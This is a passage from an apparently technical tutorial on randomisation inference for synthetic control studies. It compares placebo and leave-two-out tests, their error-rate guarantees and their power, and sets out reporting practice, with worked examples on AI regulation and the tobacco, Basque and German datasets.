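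A real effect can also raise a donor's ratio above the treated unit's. If the rule lowered A's outcome by 3.4 and A has a weight of 0.7 in C's synthetic control, that synthetic control falls by about 2.4. C then shows a gap of that size even though nothing happened there. Its mean squared gap after the start date would be about 5.7, and because C fitted so well before that date, its ratio would be about 28, larger than A's. A stronger effect would not return A to the top rank, since it raises both ratios. The evaluator should check how much weight the treated unit has in each donor's synthetic control, especially for donors that rank near the top.

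The tobacco data show how much the donors' fit before treatment can affect a ranking. *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata*, an online tutorial, gives California a ratio of 123.5, followed by Georgia at 80.0, Virginia at 79.0 and Missouri at 70.9. All three donors fitted better than California before 1989. Georgia's mean squared gap in that period was 1.46, against 3.17 for California. If Georgia's gap had been 0.94, Georgia would have ranked above California and California's result would not have been significant at 5%, even though California's mean squared gap after 1989 was more than three times Georgia's.

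### Tempting repairs

An evaluator whose treated unit ranks first of eight may want a smaller p-value than 0.125. One way to get it is to leave the treated unit out of the count:

$$p_{\text{approx}} = p - \frac{1}{N}.$$

In the example this approximate p-value is 0, which overstates the evidence. The test rejects whenever the treated unit ranks first, and under the null that happens one time in eight. In general the test's size is $(\lfloor N\alpha \rfloor + 1)/N$, which always exceeds $\alpha$. A nominal 5% test has a true size of 12.5% with eight units, 5.9% with 17 and 10% with 20. Dividing the count by $N-1$ instead of $N$ still gives a p-value of 0 in the example.

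The approximate test can also miss large effects. Lei and Sudijono prove that when $\alpha$ is below $1/N$ and the statistic is the error after the start date, there are data for which the test has almost no power, no matter how large the effect is. For instance, if each of two jurisdictions is the other's entire synthetic control, their gaps are always equal in size, so neither can rank first on its own.

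A randomised p-value solves the size problem. The researcher draws a random number $U$ between 0 and 1 and reports $p - U/N$. With eight units and the treated one ranked first, $p$ is 1/8, so the reported value is at most 0.05 when $U$ is at least 0.6, which happens 40% of the time. Under the null, the treated unit ranks first one time in eight, so the Type I error rate is 0.4/8, or exactly 5%.

The drawback is that a random draw decides whether the result is significant. Even an enormous effect would be significant only 40% of the time, and two researchers with the same data could reach opposite conclusions. A researcher could also try several random seeds and report only a favourable one. With five seeds, the chance that at least one gives a significant result is $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92%. With enough seeds, the procedure becomes the approximate test, with its inflated error rate. Committing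 to a seed in advance would prevent this selection, but the result would still depend on the draw.

A 10% level is legitimate if the evaluator chooses it before seeing the gaps. Rejection at that level requires at least ten units, so it doesn't help in the example, which has fewer. With 10 to 19 units, a 10% test rejects only when the treated unit ranks first. Reporting "first of 17, which has a probability of 5.9% under uniform assignment" is then more informative than "significant at 10%". If the evaluator moves to 10% because a 5% test failed to reject, the Type I error rate is that of the 10% test, even if the write-up reports the 5% test first.

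A one-sided test has the same smallest possible p-value, $1/N$, but it can improve the treated unit's rank when the donors ahead of it moved in the opposite direction. If A's outcome fell and the new office made B's rise, a one-sided test for a fall would rank A first again and return the p-value from 0.25 to 0.125. Such a test needs a statistic that keeps the sign of the gap, and a direction chosen beforehand. With 20 units, an evaluator who picks the direction after seeing the result rejects if the treated unit has either the lowest or the highest value, so a nominal 5% test has a size of 10%.

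Firpo and Possebom (2018), in *Synthetic Control Method*, used a one-sided test on the Basque data because they were interested only in negative effects of terrorism on income. The p-value was 3/17, or 0.18. After they dropped three regions that had fitted poorly before the start date, it was 2/14, or 0.14, which they called "a reasonable value to reject the null hypothesis" given the small sample. Neither result is significant at the usual 5% or 10% level. Rejecting at 2/14 means accepting a Type I error rate of 14%, and the small sample does not reduce that rate. Lei and Sudijono ran the test on all 17 regions with the ordinary prediction-error ratio and got a p-value of 0.41.

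### Choosing a statistic and dropping donors

The proof of validity holds for any statistic that treats all units alike, so the choice of statistic matters mainly for power, the probability of detecting a real effect. Firpo and Possebom compared five statistics on simulated data with 20 units, 15 periods before the policy and 10 after it. The effect grew each period by a fixed number of standard deviations of the outcome. They ran 3,000 simulations for each effect size and tested at the 10% level. For the three statistics based on synthetic controls, they also reran the test without any donor whose mean squared gap before the policy was more than five times the treated unit's.

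| Statistic | Rejects with no effect | Growth of 0.25 per period | Growth of 1 per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute gap after the policy | 10% | 36% | 63% |
| – poorly fitted donors dropped | 13% | 56% | 76% |
| Prediction-error ratio | 10% | 49% | 72% |
| – poorly fitted donors dropped | 6% | 44% | 65% |
| t-statistic of the gaps after the policy | 10% | 80% | 94% |
| – poorly fitted donors dropped | 6% | 76% | 90% |
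| Difference from the donors' plain average | 10% | 36% | 60% |
| Difference-in-differences | 10% | 36% | 63% |

The t-statistic, which is the average gap divided by its standard error across the later periods, had the most power against this steadily growing effect. It would do badly if a rule first lowered the outcome and later raised it, because the gaps would cancel. The prediction-error ratio avoids this problem by squaring the gaps, and it had more power than the two statistics that do not use a synthetic control. An evaluator who expects a steady effect in one direction has good reason to choose the t-statistic, but must do so before seeing the results.

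Researchers drop poorly fitted donors because a synthetic control that missed a donor's outcome before the start date will probably miss it afterwards too. In the example, F has the largest mean squared gap after the start date, so a test based on that gap alone ranks A second and gives a p-value of 0.25. F's gap before the start date was 12 times A's. If the evaluator drops F, A ranks first of seven and the p-value is 0.143. In the tobacco study, Abadie and colleagues tried cut-offs of 20 and five times California's error.

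Ferman and Pinto (2017), in *Placebo Tests for Synthetic Controls*, point out that this practice removes donors that fitted worse than the treated unit but keeps those that fitted better, which tend to have smaller gaps later too. The treated unit then looks more unusual than it is, which explains the 13% false-positive rate in the table. For placebo graphs, they recommend dividing each donor's gaps by the square root of its own mean squared gap before the start date, then multiplying by the same quantity for the treated unit. The prediction-error ratio already makes this kind of adjustment, so dropping donors as well only reduces the test's power.

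Dropping donors also raises the lowest possible p-value. The Stata tutorial's graph keeps only the donors whose pre-treatment error was at most twice California's, which leaves 19 of the 38. A p-value based on those states and California could not be lower than 1/20. If the cut-off had removed one more state, the minimum would have been 1/19, too high to reject at the 5% level.

An evaluator who still wants a fit requirement should set one fixed limit in advance and apply it to every unit. If the treated unit fails, the evaluator does not run the test. If it passes, under uniform assignment it is equally likely to be any of the units that passed, so the proof holds with $N$ equal to their number. The proof does not hold when the limit is a multiple of the treated unit's own error, because the set of remaining units then depends on which unit adopted the rule.

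Selection on fit can distort even a test based on the ratio. Researchers usually report a synthetic control only when it fits the treated unit well, but they keep the donors regardless of fit. Ferman and Pinto simulated this practice with 20 periods before the policy and no link between treatment and outcomes. In one setting, only 13% of the simulations met a strict standard of fit, and among those, a test at the 5% level rejected the true null 10.3% of the time. The distortion was very mild when a good fit was almost certain.

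### Non-significant results and confidence sets

A p-value above 0.05 can mean several things. Lei and Sudijono obtained 0.059 for German reunification and 0.41 for terrorism in the Basque Country, both with 17 units. West Germany ranked first, the most extreme result the test could give, while the Basque Country ranked seventh. Calling both "no significant effect" hides this difference, and calling either "no effect" is wrong. With 17 units, the smallest possible p-value is 1/17, or about 0.059, so a 5% test cannot reject whatever the data are.

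A significant result lets the evaluator reject the sharp null, but this implies only that the rule had some effect somewhere at some time. To judge the size of the effect, the evaluator needs a confidence set, which is the range of effects that the test doesn't reject.

Firpo and Possebom obtain one by inverting the test. Take a hypothetical constant effect $c$. If the rule really changed the outcome by $c$, subtracting $c$ from the treated unit's outcomes after the start date recovers what would have happened without the rule. The evaluator then runs the ordinary placebo test on the adjusted data and gets a p-value $p(c)$. The weights stay the same because they depend only on earlier data. The confidence set contains every $c$ that the test does not reject:

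$$C_{1-\alpha} = \{\, c : p(c) > \alpha \,\}.$$

In the example, suppose A's average gap after the rule is −3.4 and A has no weight in any donor's synthetic control. A's mean squared gap of 12.0 is then $3.4^2$ plus 0.44 of variation around the average, and its adjusted ratio is

$$R_A(c) = \frac{(-3.4 - c)^2 + 0.44}{0.5}.$$

At $\alpha = 12.5\%$, the test rejects $c$ only if A ranks first. The 87.5% confidence set therefore contains every $c$ for which A's ratio is no larger than B's 9.0. It runs from −5.4 to −1.4 and excludes zero. If B's ratio rises to 25, the set runs from −6.9 to 0.1 and includes zero.

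With eight units, $p(c)$ is never below 0.125, so the usual 95% confidence set includes every value of $c$, even an effect of minus one million jobs. The same happens whenever $\alpha$ is below $1/N$. A 95% confidence interval with finite limits from a placebo test on eight jurisdictions is a sign that the researcher used the approximate p-value or some other method. Firpo and Possebom's Basque sets, based on 14 regions, have a confidence level of 12/14, or 86%. With 14 units, the highest level that can give a bounded set is 13/14, or 93%.

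These ranges also depend on the assumed shape of the effect. Firpo and Possebom give a second version for an effect that starts at zero and grows by the same amount each period, which would suit a rule that companies adapt to gradually. The evaluator should choose the shape in advance. The guarantee still requires uniform assignment.

If a 95% set is unbounded, the evaluator can still report the estimated gap, the treated unit's rank, the smallest possible p-value, and a confidence set at a level that $N$ allows. Ferguson and Ross (2021), in *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error*, offer an option that does not use probability. They assume that the synthetic control's weights are no further from correct for the treated unit than for a particular donor, then calculate which effects are consistent with that assumption. Repeating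 this for each donor shows how large the error in the weights would have to be before a zero effect became plausible.

Ferguson and Ross's method does not depend on a good fit before the start date. Such a fit can be misleading. In the tobacco data, Virginia's synthetic control closely tracked the state's sales before 1989 but predicted its sales in 2000 poorly. Ferguson and Ross say their ranges are not a statistical inference procedure, so an evaluator should not present them as confidence intervals.

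## Running the leave-two-out test

The placebo test gives each jurisdiction a single score, so with eight jurisdictions its p-value cannot fall below 1/8. The leave-two-out test scores each jurisdiction many times, against two others at a time and with a different set of donors each time. Lei and Sudijono describe it as a tournament. Like the placebo test, it assumes uniform assignment and the sharp null hypothesis.

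### The tournament

1. Take the treated unit, $I$, and any two donors, $i$ and $j$.
2. Set all three aside. Fit a synthetic control for each of them on the remaining $N-3$ units, using only data from before the start date.
3. Compute the statistic, usually the prediction-error ratio, for each of the three. The treated unit wins the match if its value is strictly the largest.
4. Repeat this for every pair of donors. The p-value is the share of matches that the treated unit does not win.

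In symbols,

$$p_{\text{LTO}} = \frac{2}{(N-1)(N-2)} \sum_{i<j} \mathbf{1}\big\{ R_I^{(ij)} \le \max\big(R_i^{(ij)}, R_j^{(ij)}\big) \big\},$$

where the sum runs over pairs of donors and $R_k^{(ij)}$ is unit $k$'s statistic in the match between $I$, $i$ and $j$. A tie for the largest value counts as a match the treated unit did not win.

In the example with eight jurisdictions, A has seven donors, which form 21 pairs. Each match leaves five donors for the fits. The test takes 63 fits, and its p-value moves in steps of 1/21, or 0.048. Three invented matches show how the results can vary.

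| Competitors | Fitted on | A's ratio | Other ratios | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | D, E, F, G, H | 15.0 | B 10.2, C 5.1 | A |
| A, B, D | C, E, F, G, H | 19.5 | B 8.8, D 4.7 | A |
| A, C, D | B, E, F, G, H | 4.5 | C 6.0, D 3.9 | C |

A's ratio changes because its synthetic control changes. Suppose C and D carry most of the weight in A's usual synthetic control. When both are left out, the synthetic control fits A badly before the start date, so A's ratio drops and A loses to C. If A wins the other 18 matches, its p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, compared with 0.125 in the placebo test.

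The tournament also prevents the rule's effect on A from creating a false gap in an opponent, which could happen in the placebo test. A is never a donor for a unit it competes against, so a large effect on A raises only A's own ratio.

A has to beat two opponents at once, however, which makes the test harsher than a ranking on any unit that isn't at the top. Suppose refitting never changed anyone's ratio. A unit ranked $r$ would then win only the matches in which both opponents ranked below it, and its p-value would be

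$$1 - \frac{(N-r)(N-r-1)}{(N-1)(N-2)} .$$

The top-ranked unit would get a p-value of 0. With eight units, the second-ranked would get 6/21, or 0.286, compared with 0.25 in the placebo test. A donor with an unusual outcome, such as B after the AI company opened its office there, appears in six of A's 21 matches, and A can lose all six because of it.

### The guarantee

Under the sharp null, the winner of every possible match is fixed, and so is the p-value that each unit would get if it were treated. Lei and Sudijono call a unit "strange" if that p-value is $\alpha$ or less. If $s$ of the $N$ units are strange, uniform assignment selects a strange unit for treatment with probability $s/N$, which is the Type I error rate. The proof shows that $s$ cannot be large.

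Each unit plays $\binom{N-1}{2}$ matches, and a strange unit wins at least a share $1-\alpha$ of them. A match has at most one winner. So the strange units together cannot win more matches than there are matches with at least one strange unit in them:

$$(1-\alpha)\, s \binom{N-1}{2} \;\le\; \binom{N}{3} - \binom{N-s}{3} .$$

With eight units and $\alpha = 5\%$, a strange unit has to win at least 20 of its 21 matches. Two strange units would need 40 wins, but both are in six of the same matches, so only $21 + 21 - 6 = 36$ matches involve either of them. So at most one unit can be strange, and the Type I error rate is at most 1/8.

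For general $N$ and any $\alpha$ below 2/3, solving the inequality gives

$$P(p_{\text{LTO}} \le \alpha) \le \frac{\lfloor N f(N,\alpha) \rfloor}{N},$$

$$f(N,\alpha) = \frac{3 - \frac{3}{N} - \sqrt{9\left(1-\frac1N\right)^2 - 12\left(-\frac{4}{3N^2} + \frac1N + \alpha\left(1-\frac1N\right)\left(1-\frac2N\right)\right)}}{2} .$$

Lei and Sudijono derive simpler rules from this formula. If $\alpha$ is below $1/(N-1)$, the ceiling is $1/N$. If $N$ is above 6 and $N\alpha$ is below a number slightly under 4, the ceiling is at most $(\lfloor N\alpha \rfloor + 1)/N$, which is the size of the approximate placebo test that leaves the treated unit out of the count. For a 5% test, these conditions hold for every $N$ from 7 to 79. As $N$ grows, the ceiling approaches 5.08% for a 5% test and 10.4% for a 10% test.

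| Units ($N$) | Donors per fit | Matches | Step in the p-value | Ceiling, 5% test | Ceiling, 10% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 10 | 0.100 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| 8 | 5 | 21 | 0.048 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 12 | 9 | 55 | 0.018 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| 17 | 14 | 120 | 0.008 | 5.9% | 11.8% |
| 20 | 17 | 171 | 0.006 | 5.0% | 10.0% |
| 39 | 36 | 703 | 0.001 | 5.1% | 10.3% |

Adding matches makes the p-values much finer, but the guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate still moves in steps of $1/N$. With 12 units, an evaluator can obtain a p-value of 0.018, but the proof guarantees only that a p-value that small occurs by chance at most 8.3% of the time. The p-value is zero when the treated unit wins every match, and with eight units this can happen with probability 1/8 even if the rule had no effect.

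To find what the proof supports for a given result, the evaluator can substitute the observed p-value for $\alpha$. For A, the observed p-value is 1/21 and the ceiling is 1/8, the same 0.125 that the placebo test gave. If the evaluator reported "p = 0.048" without the ceiling, most readers would assume a false-positive rate of about 5%, but the proof only guarantees a rate of at most 12.5%.

With about 20 units, the ceiling is only slightly above 5%. The donor pool built earlier for California's SB 53 had 17 states, so $N$ is 18 and the ceiling is 5.6%. An evaluator could reasonably accept that, but 12.5% or 16.7% would be much harder to accept.

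The evaluator can invert this test into a confidence set, as with the placebo test, and the same ceiling applies. A nominal 95% set contains every hypothetical effect at which A would fail to win in more than 5% of its matches. With eight units, that means at least two of the 21. Unlike the 95% placebo set for eight units, this set can have finite limits, but its guaranteed coverage is 87.5%, the same as that of the bounded placebo set computed earlier.

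### Conditional and unconditional validity

The leave-two-out test's proven error rate is no better than that of rejecting whenever the treated unit ranks first, so the case for using it depends on a distinction between two kinds of validity.

A test is conditionally valid if its Type I error rate is at most $\alpha$ for each fixed set of outcomes, with only the choice of treated unit left to chance. It is unconditionally valid if the error rate is at most $\alpha$ when averaged over the noise in the outcomes as well. Conditional validity is the stronger requirement. Because of the $1/N$ floor, no conditionally valid test can have any power when $\alpha$ is below $1/N$ unless it uses a random draw to decide whether to reject. Other kinds of randomisation do not solve the problem either. Alvarez and colleagues point out that a test that flips the signs of the estimates always returns a p-value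 of 1 when there is one treated unit.

The leave-two-out test gives up conditional validity for a chance at the unconditional kind. With $\alpha$ below $1/(N-1)$, a dataset contains either no strange unit or exactly one. In the first case the conditional error rate is zero, and in the second it is $1/N$. If $q$ is the share of possible datasets that contain a strange unit, the unconditional error rate is

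$$\frac{q}{N} .$$

A 5% test is therefore unconditionally valid if $q$ is at most $0.05N$. This limit is 40% with eight units, 60% with 12 and 85% with 17.

In the approximate placebo test, some unit always ranks first, so $q$ is 1 in every dataset without ties and the error rate is always $1/N$. In the tournament, B may beat E with one set of donors and lose to it with another, so there may be no unit that wins nearly all its matches. The improvement comes entirely from these reversals. If refitting left the order unchanged, the top unit would win all its matches, $q$ would be 1, and the leave-two-out test would reject in the same cases as the approximate placebo test.

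Lei and Sudijono do not prove that $q$ is small, and it need not be. Suppose one of eight jurisdictions was always going to have an AI boom after the start date, for reasons unrelated to any rule. It would then dominate the tournament in almost every dataset, and the error rate would be close to 12.5%. An evaluator has only one dataset, so they cannot estimate $q$ directly. They can check whether that dataset contains a strange unit by running the tournament with each donor in the role of the treated unit. But if the strange unit is the treated one, the result looks the same whether the rule worked or the unit was already unusual.

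### The simulations

The evidence that $q$ is often small comes from experiments on the tobacco, Basque and German data. In each, Lei and Sudijono removed the jurisdiction that was actually treated, drew a smaller sample from the rest, and picked one unit uniformly at random as the new treated unit. They then added a constant effect to that unit's later outcomes, equal to roughly zero, one, two or three standard deviations of the outcome. They used the prediction-error ratio as the statistic and averaged the results over 20 samples.

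| Data, units and level | Exact placebo error | Approximate placebo error | Leave-two-out error | Power of the leave-two-out test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tobacco, 30 units, 2% | 0 | 3.3% | Below 2% | Above the approximate test for large effects, slightly below it for medium ones |
| Tobacco, 30 units, 5% | 3.3% | 6.7% | Below 3.3% | Above the exact test |
| Basque, 15 units, 5% | 0 | 6.7% | Below 5% | Above the approximate test for large effects |
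| Basque, 15 units, 10% | 6.7% | 13.3% | About 6.7% | Much above the exact test from fairly modest effects upwards |
| German, 14 units, 5% | 0 | 7.1% | Below 5% | Above the approximate test for large effects |
| German, 14 units, 10% | 7.1% | 14.3% | About 7.1% | Similar to the exact test for medium effects, well above it for large ones |

In most of the tobacco samples at the 2% level, no unit was strange and the error rate was zero. The German result at the 5% level is less reassuring. Lei and Sudijono say in their general summary that the error was below the nominal level in every experiment with $\alpha$ under $1/N$, but in discussing the German data they say it was much closer to the placebo test's 7.1% than in the other two cases.

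These results are encouraging, but they come from only three datasets. After the Basque Country is removed, 16 Spanish regions remain, so there are only 16 different samples of 15 regions, and some of the 20 draws must have been repeats. Any two German samples share at least 12 of their 14 countries. Averaging over such similar samples is a poor substitute for averaging over the datasets that could have occurred in a new study of AI jobs or patents. The samples also all had at least 14 units, so the experiments provide little evidence about a study with eight, where $q$ would have to be much lower.

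The test's performance also depends on the statistic. In a September 2023 draft, Lei and Sudijono repeated the tobacco experiment at the 2% level, using the absolute gap in the year 2000 instead of the prediction-error ratio. In most samples some unit was strange, and the average error rate was only slightly below 1/30, or 3.3%. Most of the gain in power over the approximate placebo test also disappeared. They suspected that the statistic was responsible but had no theory to explain it. An evaluator who prefers another statistic, such as the t-statistic that did well in Firpo and Possebom's simulations, cannot assume that the error rates will stay low.

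All the experiments assign treatment uniformly, so they provide no evidence about error rates when a government chooses to legislate.

Lei and Sudijono do prove one advantage over the approximate placebo test. When $\alpha$ is below $1/N$, the power of the leave-two-out test approaches 100% as the effect grows, because the treated unit's errors increase without limit while its opponents' errors stay the same. The approximate test has no such guarantee. Their proof uses the mean squared gap after the start date, but the same reasoning works for the prediction-error ratio in any given dataset, provided that no opponent's gap before the start date is exactly zero. The guarantee concerns very large effects, though. In the 2023 draft's Basque experiment, the approximate placebo test had more power when the effect was below about one standard deviation, a range that probably includes many of the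 effects an AI rule could have.

### The three studies again

Lei and Sudijono also applied the test to the original studies, with the real treated units and the original predictors. The match counts below follow from their p-values, and the last row comes from their formula.

| | Proposition 99 | Basque terrorism | German reunification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 39 | 17 | 17 |
| Exact placebo p-value | 0.026 | 0.41 | 0.059 |
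| Leave-two-out p-value | 0.024 | 0.67 | 0.042 |
| Matches not won | 17 of 703 | About 80 of 120 | 5 of 120 |
| Proven ceiling for a p-value this small | 2.6% | None | 5.9% |

Only the German result changes at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.059 from the placebo test and 0.042 from the leave-two-out test. mlsynth's *Vanilla Synthetic Control (VanillaSC)*, the documentation for a Python implementation of the test, gives this as an example of how the finer p-value can change a conclusion. However, the proven ceiling on the error rate is still 1/17, or 5.9%, so someone who declined to reject at 0.059 because they wanted a guaranteed 5% error rate still doesn't have one. The new p-value does show that West Germany's first place did not depend on one particular set of donors, since it won 115 of 120 matches with different sets.

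The Basque p-value surprised Lei and Sudijono, who had expected much smaller values from both tests. They suggest that the original analyses looked stronger because they dropped regions with a poor fit. That may explain why the Basque Country ranks only seventh, but most of the rise from 0.41 to 0.67 comes from the formula above, which requires a unit to beat two others at a time. A unit ranked seventh of 17 would get 0.625 even if refitting changed nothing. A leave-two-out p-value of 0.67 is therefore not weaker evidence than a placebo p-value of 0.41, because the two are on different scales.

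California's result depends on which variables the synthetic control matches. The p-value of 0.024 comes from matching on prices, income, age structure, beer consumption and three years of cigarette sales. When mlsynth matches on cigarette sales alone, using every year before the measure, California ranks third of 39. The placebo p-value is then 3/39, or 0.077, and the leave-two-out p-value is about 0.10. Matching on all earlier outcomes is the usual default when an evaluator has no strong reason to choose otherwise, and under it neither p-value for the field's best-known result is significant at 5%. The finer leave-two-out test does not prevent specification searching and may make it more tempting, because small changes that leave a rank unaltered can now move the p-value across 0.05.

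### The "powered" version

Because the ceiling moves in steps, the test can often reject in a few more cases without reaching the next step. Lei and Sudijono use this slack in a version they call powered. It subtracts the largest amount $c(N,\alpha)$ that leaves the ceiling unchanged, then adds back a negligible constant so that the result stays just below the next step:

$$p_{\text{powered}}(\alpha) = p_{\text{LTO}} - c(N,\alpha) + \delta .$$

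The test rejects when this is at most $\alpha$. In the tobacco simulation at the 2% level, the ordinary version rejects if the treated state wins at least 398 of its 406 matches, and the powered version rejects if it wins at least 393. The powered version had close to the same power for medium effects as the approximate placebo test, and its average error rate stayed below 2%. In the experiment at the 5% level, it closed about half of the gap in power with the placebo test. It lowers the German p-value from 0.042 to 0.030 and California's from 0.024 to 0.022, and the Basque p-value becomes 0.66.

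These adjusted figures are not p-values, though they are easily mistaken for them. When $\alpha$ is below $1/(N-1)$, the subtraction is

$$c(N,\alpha) = \frac{1}{N-1} - \alpha ,$$

so $\alpha$ cancels out of the decision. The powered test rejects whenever $p_{\text{LTO}}$ is below $1/(N-1)$, whatever level the evaluator chose. With eight units, that means A may fail to win at most two of its 21 matches, and the rule is identical for a 5% test, a 1% test and a 0.1% test. The example's p-value of 1/21 would turn into −0.045 for a 5% test. West Germany's 0.042 is below 1/16, so the powered test would also declare reunification significant at the 0.1% level. The ceiling is 5.9% in every case.

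An evaluator who uses the powered version should therefore state the decision rule and its ceiling: "We reject if the treated unit wins at least 19 of 21 matches, which has a probability of at most 12.5% under the null." Calling the result "significant at 1%" would be seriously misleading. The evaluator should also report the ordinary p-value, since that is the one other researchers can compare with their own.

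### The cost of losing two more donors

Each fit in the tournament has two fewer units to draw on than a fit in the placebo test. Losing two units matters little when there are 39 but a great deal when there are eight. It matters most when the treated unit depends on a few donors, as it usually does.

Each donor is an opponent in $N-2$ of the treated unit's matches, and the treated unit's synthetic control excludes it in those matches. With eight units, that is six of 21 matches. Suppose only D resembles A closely, and A fits so badly without D that its ratio falls below an opponent's. A could then lose those six matches and get a p-value of 0.286, however sharply its outcome changed relative to its ordinary synthetic control. If A depends on two donors, its synthetic control lacks at least one of them in 11 of the 21 matches. In the tobacco data, Utah and Nevada together carry 57% of the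 weight in synthetic California, but the synthetic control lacks at least one of them in only 73 of the 703 matches.

The evaluator can check for this before looking at any outcome after the start date, by fitting the treated unit with each pair of donors left out in turn and recording its mean squared gap before the rule. If the gap is many times larger for some pairs than for others, the treated unit will probably lose those matches. A non-significant result would then reflect the thin donor pool more than the size of the effect. The treated unit may also fall outside the range that the remaining donors can reproduce, even if it was inside the range of the full pool.

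The test also needs at least four units. With exactly four, each synthetic control consists of a single donor. The comparison for the Illinois audit requirement has only three, so no donors remain and the test cannot run.

Leaving out more units would not help. If the evaluator set aside three donors at a time, there would be 35 comparisons involving A, each fit would have only four donors, and the ceiling for a 5% test would still be 12.5%. Leaving out one donor at a time keeps more of the pool but makes the p-values coarse again. *Unit-Level Conformal Inference for Panel Counterfactuals* (Liu and Xu, 2026) uses the one-donor version for a different purpose, to build an interval for the effect in each period. Its method assumes that the treated unit's prediction errors without the rule would be exchangeable with the donors', so the treated unit would have been no harder to predict than the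 donors. It does not require random assignment.

### Software and reporting

Lei and Sudijono have published R code for their simulations, which uses the same Synth package as the original studies. In Python, the mlsynth package runs the test with `inference="lto"`. It returns the ordinary p-value, the powered figure, and the ceiling (as `type_i_bound`). The number of fits grows with the square of the number of donors. California's 703 matches take 2,109 fits, which mlsynth completes in under two minutes when matching on outcomes alone. Matching on other predictors is much slower because each fit also requires a search for the importance weights. Users can limit the number of pairs, but the p-value then covers only some of the matches and the proof no longer applies directly. As of June 2026, the package did not include the weighted version of the test, which allows for unequal assignment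 probabilities.

An evaluator who runs both tests in mlsynth should set `placebo_includes_treated=True` for the ordinary placebo test. According to the November 2026 documentation, mlsynth by default leaves the treated unit out of the donors' pools in that test, but the placebo p-value depends on handling every unit the same way. The leave-two-out test needs no change because all three competitors in a match already share one pool.

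The same package's documentation calls the leave-two-out test "close to a free upgrade" on the placebo test. That is fair for the number of assumptions, which is the same. But with fewer than 20 units the evaluator exchanges a test that never exceeds its nominal level for one that may, and gives up two donors in every fit. A report of the result should therefore include:

- the number of units, the number of matches, and how many the treated unit did not win;
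- the proven ceiling for the observed p-value, next to the p-value itself;
- the exact placebo p-value for the same specification;
- the donors that won matches against the treated unit, and whether the losses occurred mainly when one particular donor was missing from its synthetic control.

For jurisdiction A, this would read: "A won 20 of 21 matches (p = 0.048). If the rule had no effect and each of the eight jurisdictions was equally likely to adopt it, the probability of a result this extreme would be at most 12.5%. The placebo p-value is 0.125. A's only loss was to C, in the match that excluded C and D as donors."

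## What the guarantees mean when a government chose to legislate

Both tests assume that every jurisdiction was equally likely to adopt the rule. In reality, whether a jurisdiction adopts an AI rule depends on its companies, voters and politicians, so some are far more likely to adopt one than others. The tests still produce a p-value when the assumption fails, but the error rates given so far no longer apply.

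### The error rate without equal chances

Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that unit $i$ is the one that adopts the rule. Under the sharp null, the ratios are the same whichever unit adopts it. The test would therefore reject if certain units were the adopter and not if others were. Call the first group $S$. In the placebo test, $S$ consists of the $\lfloor N\alpha \rfloor$ units with the largest ratios. A false rejection occurs exactly when the adopter belongs to $S$, so

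$$P(\text{reject}) = \sum_{i \in S} \pi_i .$$

If every unit is equally likely to adopt the rule, the sum is the usual $\lfloor N\alpha \rfloor / N$. If the test rejects only for the top-ranked unit, the sum has a single term, and the Type I error is that unit's probability of adopting the rule.

Suppose one of eight jurisdictions is a technology hub with a 50% chance of being the adopter. No mixture of the other seven can reproduce its growth, so its gap widens after the start date and its ratio is the largest whether or not it has a rule. (A poor fit before the start date would make the ratio smaller.) An evaluator who rejects when the adopter ranks first would report an error rate of 12.5%, but the true rate is 50%. If the top-ranked jurisdiction had only a 1% chance of adopting the rule, the error rate would be 1%.

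The probability $\pi_i$ is conditional on exactly one jurisdiction in the test having adopted the rule. If jurisdiction $i$ would legislate with probability $e_i$, independently of the others, then

$$\pi_i = \frac{o_i}{\sum_j o_j}, \qquad o_i = \frac{e_i}{1-e_i}.$$

The hub's $\pi_i$ of 50% could arise, for example, if the hub had a 50% chance of legislating and each of the other seven had a 12.5% chance. If the others had a 5% chance each, the hub's $\pi_i$ would be 73%.

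Unequal chances do not distort the test on their own. If $S$ contains $m$ units, the error rate can also be written as

$$\frac{m}{N} + N\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\pi_i, \mathbf{1}\{i \in S\}\big),$$

where the covariance is taken across the $N$ units. The test rejects too often when the units likely to legislate are also the ones with large ratios, and too rarely when they have small ones.

In practice the ratios contain noise, so the hub may rank first in some possible datasets and not in others. Let $h$ be the share in which it ranks first, and suppose the noise doesn't affect who legislates. The hub has a 1/2 chance of legislating and each of the other seven jurisdictions has a 1/14 chance, so the error rate is $h/2 + (1-h)/14$.

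| How often the hub would rank first without a rule | Type I error |
|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 30% | 20.0% |
| 50% | 28.6% |
| 100% | 50.0% |

The first row shows that the usual error rate holds even when some governments are much more likely to legislate than others, as long as the hub is no more likely than any other government to rank first.

The leave-two-out test has the same weakness. With eight units and a 5% level, at most one unit can win enough matches to reject, and the error rate in a given dataset is that unit's probability of adopting the rule. If the hub is nearly always that unit, the error rate is close to 50%. With fewer than 20 units, the exact placebo test at 5% keeps its guarantee only because it never rejects.

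### Equal chances after adjustment

One way to defend uniform assignment is to accept that legislatures differ and try to adjust for the differences. Bottmer and colleagues make this defence and add that applied researchers already rely on their units being comparable, often informally. For an AI rule, this would mean comparing only jurisdictions that had about the same chance of legislating, judged by such things as the size of their AI sector and their record on technology law.

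An evaluator of SB 53 has to exclude New York and Illinois from the donor pool, though they most resembled California in their willingness to regulate frontier AI. The remaining states did not legislate, so on average they were probably less likely than California to do so. Matching them more strictly on political or economic traits would shrink the pool of 17 donors, which is already too small for a 5% test.

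Bottmer and colleagues suggest replacing the yes-or-no decision about including a unit with an estimate of its chance of adopting the rule. They prove that for any set of synthetic control weights, some set of adoption probabilities makes the estimator unbiased. In their example with three states, one lies midway between the other two before the policy. The middle state's synthetic control is an equal mixture of the outer two, and each outer state's synthetic control is the middle state alone. The estimator is unbiased if the middle state has a one-half chance of adopting the policy and each outer state has a one-quarter chance.

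An early AI regulator is more likely to be an outer state, meaning one whose outcome is near the top or bottom of the range. Suppose three states have outcomes of 40, 50 and 60 and the rule has no effect. The estimated effects would be −10, 0 and +10. If the state at 60 adopts the rule with probability one half and the others with probability one quarter each, the average estimate is +2.5. For the estimates to be unbiased, units that are central among their donors need the highest probabilities of adoption, so the method performs worst when the leading state is also the most likely to legislate. This result concerns bias, and the right probabilities would not by themselves make an unweighted placebo test valid.

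### Exchangeable outcomes instead of random assignment

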